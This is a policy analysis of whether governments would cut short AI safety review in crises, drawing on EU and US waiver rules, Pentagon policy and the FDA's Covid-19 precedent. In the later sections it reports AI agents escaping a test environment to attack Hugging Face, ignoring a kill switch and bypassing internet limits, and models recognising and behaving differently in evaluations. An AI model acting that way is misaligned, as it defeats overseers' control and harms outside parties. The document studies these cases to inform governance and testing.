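| EU AI Act, Article 46: temporary authorization | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure | A limited period, while the normal assessment continues | Other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object |
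| EU AI Act, Article 46: use before authorization | Police or civil protection authorities | Urgent public security reasons, or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety | Until the market surveillance authority rules | If it refuses, use must stop immediately |
| EU AI Act, national security exclusion | No formal decision | Use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | No limit | None under the Act |
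| Waiver for "high-impact" federal AI | The agency's chief AI officer | A safeguard would increase overall risk, or unacceptably impede critical work | No fixed limit | Annual reassessment and a report to the White House budget office |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No stated limit | Legal review still applies |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | A board within the department | A rule outside statute is slowing the use of AI | No stated limit | Internal |

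### Europe

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts emergency calls or screens job applicants. Before selling one, a developer must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets them. Developers usually do this themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside body. Once these duties take effect, Article 46 will let national authorities temporarily allow a system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

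Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency lines, and a company has a new system for sorting calls but has not finished its assessment. Under Article 46, the national authority could grant a justified request to let the region use the system temporarily. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the company must finish the normal procedure without undue delay. Article 46 therefore relaxes the procedure but formally keeps the standard, whereas an EUA allows weaker evidence of effectiveness. An official who has to decide overnight, however, would probably rely heavily on the company's own claims about the system.

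In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system and request authorization during or after its use. If the request fails, they must also discard everything the system produced. This requirement is a sensible deterrent, but it cannot undo actions already taken on the system's output, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong address.

If other countries object to an ordinary authorization, the Commission can investigate and, if it finds the authorization unjustified, have it withdrawn. AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the exceptions in those laws instead.

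Article 46 does not apply to frontier models as such. The Act treats them separately, as general-purpose models, and requires the developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so there is no approval for an emergency authorization to replace. Article 46 could still cover a high-risk system built on a frontier model.

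The national security exclusion is much wider. A ministry does not have to apply for it, explain itself or stop by a certain date. National law and human rights law may still apply, but the AI Act does not. The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if the army lends its system to the police for ordinary investigations, that use comes under the Act.

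### American federal agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set rules for AI that agencies use in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test each system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a person responsible for it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular use by explaining in writing why one of the grounds in the table applies.

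Like an EUA, the waiver covers one product and requires stated reasons. OMB also expects agencies to publish summaries of their waivers. But the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants the system, while the FDA is at least separate from the companies that apply to it. "Critical" work is also a broad ground for a waiver, since most agencies would describe their work that way during an emergency. The OMB rules do not cover national security systems.

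### The military

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most new weapons of this kind twice, before development and before use. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review, but not the check that the weapon is lawful. The waiver does not remove the directive's separate rules on testing.

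The waiver may matter less than what the directive leaves out. The military uses frontier models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Harris and Cho. The directive does not cover cyber tools, and software that only helps an officer plan an attack is not an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon might therefore not need this waiver to use a new model during a cyberattack.

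Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy goes further, treating testing, certification and security approvals as possible obstacles and setting up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. It argues that moving too slowly is a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not fully follow its users' intentions. It also aims to give the military the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so in principle even its testing rules might be open to waiver.

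Other instructions have the opposite aim. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president told national security agencies in a memorandum of 5 June to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, but also to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps has said in guidance that the new term does not change the rules on responsible use.

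A developer can also limit military use through its contract, as Anthropic tried to do. The January strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use, which ruled out the company's two exceptions. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, but not Anthropic's.

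## Whether a crisis would lead governments to bypass AI review

In 2020 the FDA kept to its vaccine standard under pressure but authorized two treatments on thin evidence, so its record alone cannot show what a government would do about AI in a crisis. A government bypasses review if it skips the review of an AI system or accepts less evidence than the review would normally produce. Hiring more testers, or starting them earlier, doesn't count. The decision would depend heavily on the kind of crisis, because a government has little reason to waive the tests on a new model if models already on sale can meet the need.

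### Four kinds of crisis

In a pandemic, scientists would want AI to help design vaccines, pick out existing drugs worth testing and plan trials. Already-released models and specialist tools could probably do much of this. A better model might also save less time than expected. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days of an eleven-month process, so a model that designed it instantly would have saved only two days.

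The main obstacle to using AI in a pandemic would probably be the developers' own safeguards. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattack abilities, and the Commerce Department's testing centre cannot block a model's release. But developers train their models to refuse some questions about dangerous viruses that a vaccine researcher may need answered. The obvious solution is to give vetted laboratories a version with fewer restrictions, which means accepting less evidence about misuse for a small group of users. Software that diagnosed patients would still go to the FDA, which used both EUAs and enforcement discretion for such products in 2020.

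In a war, commanders would want AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, organize supplies, and attack or defend computer networks. Released models already do some of this, but the armed forces would want each new model quickly in case the enemy had a better one. The rules that would delay them are mostly the military's own, and its leaders can waive many of them. They would probably accept less evidence when reviewing weapons and skip formal review for software that does not count as a weapon.

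A large cyberattack is the strongest reason to use an unreleased model, because developers hold back the ability that defenders would need. Harris and Cho report that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to only about 50 partners. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals through a flaw nobody can find, and a model on the fifth day of its 30-day government review could find it. Officials and the developer could agree to send it to the hospitals' security teams on the sixth day. They would lose 24 days of testing but would not have to suspend any rule, because the review is voluntary and has no minimum length. They would be much less likely to release the model to the public, since the attackers could use it too.

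Releasing a model could not answer a rival's sudden lead. If a Chinese company moved well ahead of every American one, the United States would want faster progress in general and would see any test that took time as an obstacle. Before he signed the June 2026 order on frontier models, President Trump told reporters that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump signs scaled back AI executive order*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* predicts that competitive pressure will grow among both nations and developers as AI speeds up AI research. The government would most likely lower the standard of evidence for everyone and set no end date, because the competition would have no obvious finish.

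*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which such pressure could lead to disaster. A developer's tests show that its newest model may soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company uses the model for AI research anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will otherwise get ahead. The American review comes before a model goes to outside partners, so it does not cover this kind of use inside the company that built the model.

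China could face the same pressure. Developers there must pass a review before releasing a model. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), they must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values and is adequately reliable. If an American lead alarmed Chinese officials, they could relax this legal requirement, whereas review in the United States is only voluntary.

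### What the Iran war shows about testing

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines surveillance footage, intelligence reports and other battlefield data. Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, helped suggest and rank targets.

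GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that a person still made the final decision. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten officers sharing the decisions around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target. An expert quoted by GZERO Media said Israeli operators in Gaza had accepted a similar system's recommendations "pretty uncritically".

Claude and Maven were already in daily use across much of the military before the war and had been developing together for about a year, according to the Washington Post's sources, cited in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon, now also known as the Department of War, had also started loosening its rules. Its January strategy (Department of War, 2026), issued seven weeks before the first strikes, told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth called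 testing and other barriers "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Even in peacetime, the review of autonomous weapons was not very demanding. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had waived it.

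The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is the main policy document issued since the war began. It ordered agencies to supply the newest models "without delay", but it also required "rigorous" testing, a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and standard test methods within 120. Kane and Chaudhry object that it did not name an office to make sure the systems were reliable or direct any money to that work. They add that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models for its most secret networks to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Their criticism is plausible, but the memorandum also promised a classified annex, which might fill some of the gaps.

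These documents show that the Pentagon was cutting back its testing requirements before the war, but not that the war itself led it to test less. The worst known incident doesn't settle that question either. On the war's first day, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. GZERO Media cites the strike as an example of how people now suspect AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That warning is about how armies use such systems, so it isn't evidence of whether either war changed how they are tested.

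The Pentagon's handling of Claude is more revealing. Hours before the bombing began, Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, giving them six months to complete the removal. The military kept using Claude in the war. One person familiar with the matter told the Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. The ban came from a dispute over contract terms, not test results. Still, if commanders could not easily give up a tool whose maker the government had just labelled a security risk, they would probably find it hard to give up one that had failed a test.

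### Why bypass is likely

In a crisis, the benefits of a new model are easy to see and the harms are uncertain. A commander can count the targets struck within hours, but it takes much longer to learn whether the strikes are winning the war. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An official deciding whether to wait for a test faces the same imbalance, because the delay is easier to see than the accident the test might prevent.

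The American review of frontier models is also voluntary and run by the executive branch. In the 2020 vaccine dispute, the White House had to persuade an agency with its own statute and a standard that companies already knew. In an AI crisis, the president who wanted the model would also be in charge of the people testing it, under an unpublished framework. He would not need a new law because of existing waivers and exclusions. The government had already cut the planned review from 90 days to 30 without a crisis.

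Officials also have incentives to move fast. The January strategy requires the leaders of the Pentagon's priority AI projects to report monthly on how quickly they deploy systems, but it sets no comparable measure of how well they test them. If an official delays a model for a month, the delay will appear in the deployment figures.

### Why it might not happen

The FDA's review of COVID-19 vaccines is the best precedent for a standard that survived political pressure. But the FDA had united staff, companies that wanted strict review, and a public meeting at which outsiders would question the data. AI review may have companies that want it to be strict, but it has neither a united staff nor a public meeting of that kind.

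The companies have some reason to want government review. OpenAI announced within days of the June order that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Some evidence also suggests that customers notice how developers behave. Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's ban, and that people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. But those customers were reacting to a quarrel about weapons and surveillance, which is easier to follow than an unfinished test. Some defence contractors, by contrast, stopped using Claude.

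The strongest evidence against bypass comes from a crisis that AI caused. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models running as agents, which could carry out long tasks without supervision. The agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* also describes a case in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and staff had to intervene by hand. Common Dreams reported that Theo Bearman, a former British government adviser on AI regulation, called the incident "a quintessential warning shot".

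Several pauses followed. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations. In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

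The companies chose these pauses themselves, and the pauses did not stop every release. On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability, although it limited the full abilities to a small group. Tighter control did not always mean more testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a safety test, and Anthropic responded to its own accidents partly by testing less for a while.

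Lawmakers have mostly proposed ways to stop dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government halt their deployment, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge that a model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes three proposals from California and Congress in a single week of November, none of which had become law. All three assume that someone could recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

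Existing emergency powers can restrict AI too. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the laws the government might use, from export controls to a 1934 act that allows it to seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. They thought the government was unlikely to use the 1934 act. It might try to use another law on their list, the Defense Production Act, to get early access to a model rather than restrict it, much as it used that act to get supplies for vaccine makers in 2020.

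The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence that governments wouldn't bypass review than it first seems. It made people want less of the AI that caused it, whereas governments would want more AI in the four crises above. A cyberattack by AI agents could have both effects. The government would then probably restrict public access to the newest models while rushing them to defenders, much as it wanted Fable 5 locked down in June until the government's own systems were stronger.

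On this evidence, a major war would very probably lead the Pentagon to use new models with less testing than its own rules require. In a severe cyberattack, officials would more likely than not shorten a review for selected defenders. A rival's lead could well prompt another general cut in review, though the recent incidents have made that harder to defend in public. A pandemic would probably not change the review of frontier models. These are judgements from a handful of cases, and the cyberattack forecast is the least certain because nobody has yet faced that choice under the 2026 order.

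### Whether the shortcuts would last

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not all the way back. This is known as the ratchet effect. Higgs was writing about the growth of government, whereas a bypass loosens a rule. But an emergency exception could persist for a similar reason, because people come to rely on it. The record of some emergency measures and AI controls is mixed:

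| Measure | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| EUAs for H7N9 bird flu tests | 2013 | Some are still in force |
| FDA exemption for laboratories' own Covid-19 tests | February 2020 | The FDA began to phase it out in November 2021 |
| Relaxed FDA rules for medical software | April 2020 | Ended in late 2023 |
| EUAs for Covid-19 vaccines | December 2020 | The FDA revoked the last of them in August 2025 |
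| Liability shield for Covid-19 products | 2020 | HHS extended it to the end of 2029 |
| Michigan governor's power to extend emergencies indefinitely | 1945 | The state's supreme court struck it down during the pandemic |
| Federal order that AI developers report their safety tests | October 2023 | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |

Most of these measures have ended, so the ratchet is at best a tendency, but several lasted well beyond the need for them. How long a measure lasted seems to depend on whether anything forced a decision about it. The FDA had tied its software policies to the public health emergency, so they ended soon after it did. The bird flu authorizations continue because nobody has to renew them.

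Voters and courts can also force a decision. In 2021 Pennsylvanians amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, according to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. The article criticizes these reforms for coming only after governors had used the powers. The reforms also concerned lockdowns, which affected everyone. Similar public opposition to a shorter test of an AI model seems unlikely.

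The 2023 executive order on AI shows that safeguards can be revoked as easily as exceptions. Bullock and colleagues explain that it used the Defense Production Act to make developers share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. A new president revoked the order on his first day in office.

The effects of a legal permission may last after it expires. Palantir remained in England's health service after the emergency data notices expired, and the American military could not quickly replace Claude. If a hospital or an army came to rely on a hurried model in its daily work, removing it would be expensive even after the waiver ended. The list above is also not a random sample, and measures that nobody contested are easy to miss.

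### Signs to watch

Some developments would suggest that bypass is becoming more likely:

- A developer sends a covered model to its partners only a few days after giving it to the government, and neither of them explains why.
- The government shortens the 30-day window again without a crisis.
- The new version of Directive 3000.09, which was due in early September, lets more officials waive the review of autonomous weapons.
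- The Pentagon meets its target of deploying new models within 30 days of their release but publishes nothing about how it tested them.

Others would suggest that it is becoming less likely:

- Congress makes the review compulsory. A power to halt dangerous models would help less, because officials need test results to know when to use it.
- Congress pays for the national security test range that NSPM-11 made subject to available funds.
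- The Pentagon tells Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the autonomous-weapons directive, as legislative language summarized by ETO AGORA requires.
- The government holds regular emergency drills, as Wasil and colleagues recommend, and practises testing a model quickly as part of them.

An international agreement would do the most to ease the pressure from a rival's lead. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. If the United States and China both accepted such a standard and could verify each other's compliance, each would have less reason to cut its own tests.

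## How far the vaccine evidence applies to AI

In December 2020, the FDA authorized a vaccine on two months of follow-up, and the decision turned out well. A government that cut short the testing of an AI model in a crisis could cite this as a precedent, but several features of the vaccines made the FDA's decision fairly safe, and most of them are weaker or missing in frontier models.

| Feature | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 | Frontier models |
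|---|---|---|
| An agreed outcome to measure | Yes, cases of Covid-19 | For some abilities, but not for safety as a whole |
| Randomized trials | Yes | For some questions |
| Harms that mostly appear within weeks | Yes | No reason to expect it |
| A product that stays the same | Yes, though the virus changed | No |
| Harms that fall on separate people | Yes | Often not |
| Use that officials can stop | Yes | Yes for hosted models, no for released weights |
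| A regulator with decades of practice | Yes | No |

### What testers can measure

Before the vaccine trials ended, the FDA and the companies agreed to count Covid-19 cases and to look for an efficacy of at least 50 per cent. Nobody has a comparable number for a frontier model. Testers can measure some abilities well. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. But officials can't tell from that score how much damage people will do with the model, or whether it will attack something nobody asked it to attack.

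After the delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute complained that no one knew what would make a model safe enough to release. Publishing the government's framework would end the secrecy, but there would still be no agreed measure of safety.

Controlled experiments are in some ways easier with AI than with vaccines, because researchers can test two models on the same task but can't give the same person both the vaccine and the placebo. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own records and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each carry out the same next step in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

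The experiment still covers only how two models handle office coding. It cannot show what happens when criminals get hold of Astra, because the whole internet would be exposed, leaving no control group for comparison.

### Harms that come late or spread

Most vaccine injuries begin within two months because they come from the body's reaction to the injection. Harm from an AI model has no similar time limit, since it may start whenever somebody finds a new way around the model's safeguards. Salvador (2024) points out in *Certified Safe*, a proposal for licensing frontier models, that new behaviour can surface throughout a model's life, partly because public release brings many more users with more varied requests.

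AI products also keep changing. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Merlin Stein, who studied FDA-style oversight for the Ada Lovelace Institute, is quoted in Tech Policy Press's *An FDA for AI?* as saying that "frontier AI" is hard to define because it is "moving all the time". Software can also become unreliable without being altered, as Epic's sepsis alarm did when Michigan's patients changed.

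Vaccine injuries such as myocarditis do not spread from person to person, so they rose roughly in proportion to the number of doses, and a few cases could warn officials before there were many more. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same faults and can act together, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. Salvador similarly argues that developers and users collect most of the rewards from AI while everybody bears the large risks.

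The rule of three sets an upper limit on the risk when a trial finds no injuries. It assumes that each volunteer's outcome is independent of the others, which makes it less reliable for AI. Testing ten thousand copies of one model on similar tasks is closer to examining one volunteer ten thousand times.

### Models that recognize a test

In vaccine trials, investigators do not tell volunteers whether they received the vaccine or the placebo, because people who knew they had the vaccine might take more risks. Unlike a vaccine, a frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They worry that such a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

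The ability of AI models to tell tests from real use is well established. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran a similar exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones. The best overall score in the 2025 study was 0.83, but the two studies used different transcripts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

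Li and colleagues had asked the models directly. A model that can answer the question correctly may never raise it in the middle of a task, so developers also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. OpenAI's report on Astra gives these rates, some of them from tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator:

| Model and setting | Share of runs with such remarks |
|---|---|
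| Original coding sessions, various models | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding | 2.8% |
| Astra, simulated coding | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| Astra, the same tests at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Astra, the same tests at maximum effort | 50.6% |

How often models remark that they are being tested depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely did so in its environments. But a model can recognize a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

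The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to mark a scenario as artificial. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. According to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic did the same with that model and found modest increases in misbehaviour, mainly in helping with misuse. Anthropic noted that suspicion of a test might be part of how the model detects bad requests, in which case it would protect real users too.

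Other experiments changed text rather than the model's internal signals. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a note saying they were being evaluated reduced bias in the answers of almost all the models tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. When OpenAI left out every coding task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

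A model might also behave worse in a test if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how far this explained the attacks. Relying on that explanation would be unwise, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits.

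Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for a hurried review because running more tests does not remove it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of the tasks it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19 per cent, about a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. They need more realistic tests, which take time to build. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

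### Recalling a model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained a poisonous solvent used in antifreeze. Salvador describes how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who tracked down the 234 gallons that remained. More than 100 people had died by then, but the rest of the medicine was in bottles that inspectors could physically collect.

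Officials can stop a hosted model even faster than a medicine, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer can cut off every user at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026. The Cato Institute reported that when the model came back, it had new guardrails and passed requests to weaker models more often. A vaccine maker, by contrast, cannot change a dose after the injection. But shutting down a model does not undo what it has already done, such as stealing data or helping someone write a virus.

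A developer that releases a model's weights can later publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the developer can store them in what amounts to a single file. According to Salvador, having that file is in effect the same as having trained the model oneself, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the file is public, people can copy it to their own machines, train the safeguards out of the model and run it without telling anyone.

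Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as releasing them, so a developer can recall a hosted model only while its weights are secure. Salvador cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that developers' security was insufficient and that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced governments. A short review is easier to defend for a hosted model that a few customers use under supervision than for weights that anyone can download, because the developer may be unable to recall open weights if the review misses something.

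### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

The FDA acquired its powers and expertise over decades. In 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, Congress let it demand evidence that drugs were safe, but gave it only 60 days to reject one. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked. When the agency chose two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines, it could draw on decades of records about when vaccine injuries appear. The American centre for testing AI has no comparable records for AI harms. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for the government to strengthen the centre and make it the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

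Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard professor who credited industry scientists with helping the FDA resist pressure in 2020, has also examined whether FDA-style approval would suit AI, in a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell titled *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Salvador favours such approval but cites the paper on one of the most troubling difficulties with it, that the risks of AI are too new for anyone to list everything that must be proven about a model. Drug reviewers ask about liver damage because earlier drugs caused it, but AI reviewers have far fewer past failures to learn from. Even with a full list, somebody would have to design a convincing experiment for each item.

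Uncertainty about what a full AI safety review should include matters even more in an emergency. An emergency use authorization is roughly a licence with some of the usual requirements unmet, and in December 2020 the FDA could name those requirements. Without an agreed list of requirements for AI, an official who halves the review of a model cannot say what has been left out.

Salvador proposes writing the list for one model at a time. The regulator and the developer would draw it up together while the model was training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with a manufacturer for a new aircraft. He expects few models to need this, because a threshold based on computing power would exclude the rest. He admits that the threshold may not last, since by late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

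The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) offers another reply, based on an argument by Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers. She has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, ignorance about AI is a reason to start demanding evidence. This is a persuasive case for a permanent regulator, but the FDA needed decades, so the argument is of little help to an official who faces a crisis next year.

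Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also treat approval as sound policy, but they warn that ordinary federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They draw a different lesson from Operation Warp Speed, which they list among cases where the government acted only after a disaster had begun. The program started two months after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. They argue that a response that late might be useless if an AI system became more capable than people and did not share human goals.

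### When early release is worth it

A simple inequality shows what these differences add up to. Releasing a product early is worth it if

*b·t* > *d·L*

where *b* is the benefit per month of having the product, *t* is the number of months saved, *d* is the added chance of a serious harm that the omitted review would have prevented, and *L* is the loss if that harm happens. The left side is what people gain by not waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of the missing review.

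The lowest published estimate of lives saved by the vaccines implies about 90,000 a month worldwide before the Omicron variant. If 10,000 of those were in the United States, and *t* is the eight months between Pfizer's EUA and its full licence, then *b·t* is 80,000 lives. This assumes that the vaccines saved the same number of lives every month and that the FDA would have taken just as long to grant the licence without an EUA. If the EUA saved only four months, the figure is 40,000.

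On the other side, suppose that a longer review would certainly have caught a side effect that kills one person in 100,000, and that 200 million people receive the vaccine in the meantime. Then *d* is 1 and *L* is 2,000 deaths, so *d·L* is 2,000 deaths and early release is clearly better.

The side effect would have to kill one person in 2,500 to reverse the answer, or one in 5,000 if early release saved only four months. By the rule of three, a trial that vaccinated about 20,000 people without a death from the vaccine made such a rate unlikely, at least for deaths within the follow-up period. The trial could have missed a deadly reaction that took longer to appear. If that reaction killed one person in 500, *L* would be 400,000, and early release would be worth it only if *d* was below 20 per cent. Experience with older vaccines suggested that *d* was far lower, and surveillance would probably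 have stopped the campaign long before it reached 200 million people.

In the earlier example, officials send a model to hospitals' security teams during a cyberattack, 24 days before its review is due to end, so *t* is 0.8 months. Every other number here is an assumption. If the model would prevent $5 billion of damage a month, *b·t* is $4 billion. The value of *d* is one in 1,000. The last column assumes that models already on sale could prevent nine-tenths of that damage, so the new one adds only $0.5 billion a month and *b·t* is $0.4 billion.

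| Loss if it goes wrong (*L*) | *d·L* | Worth it if *b* is $5 billion? | Worth it if *b* is $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.01 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | No | No |

The answer depends heavily on *L*. For vaccines, the number of people injected and the rate of injury limited *L*, but nobody knows the limit for AI. The answer depends just as much on *d*. If *d* is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the middle row becomes "No" in both columns, and no existing test can reliably tell those two chances apart.

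The calculation is barely usable when the loss is catastrophic. If *L* is the death of all eight billion people alive, a *d* of one in a million still gives 8,000 expected deaths, more than many cyberattacks would cause. To set a limit that low by the rule of three, testers would need three million independent trials that resembled real use, all without a failure. Anyone could block any release by naming a large enough disaster. But *d* counts only harms that the omitted review would have prevented. If 24 more days of testing could not have revealed a fault, skipping them adds no risk from that fault, however severe it is. Skipping tests that a model can recognize as tests adds less risk for the same reason, though this is a better argument for improving those tests than for dropping them.

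The benefit may also be smaller than it looks in a crisis, because *b* is only what the new model adds to the models people already have. If other models could already do what Fable 5 did, as many security experts argued, neither holding it back nor releasing it early would have gained much. New models do sometimes add something, though. During a test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Astra discovered and exploited two further flaws that nobody had reported. Defenders and attackers would both want that ability first, so the same improvement raises both *b* and *L*. Releasing the model only to vetted defenders keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the risk.

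### The case for speed

Critics of slower review can fairly say that AI has advantages vaccines lacked. Testers do not have to wait for volunteers to fall ill, so they can gather data quickly. Apollo ran one experiment 10,000 times and a control version 20,000 times in its three days with Astra. Developers can also release a hosted model to a few customers first, monitor the results, and fix faults without a recall.

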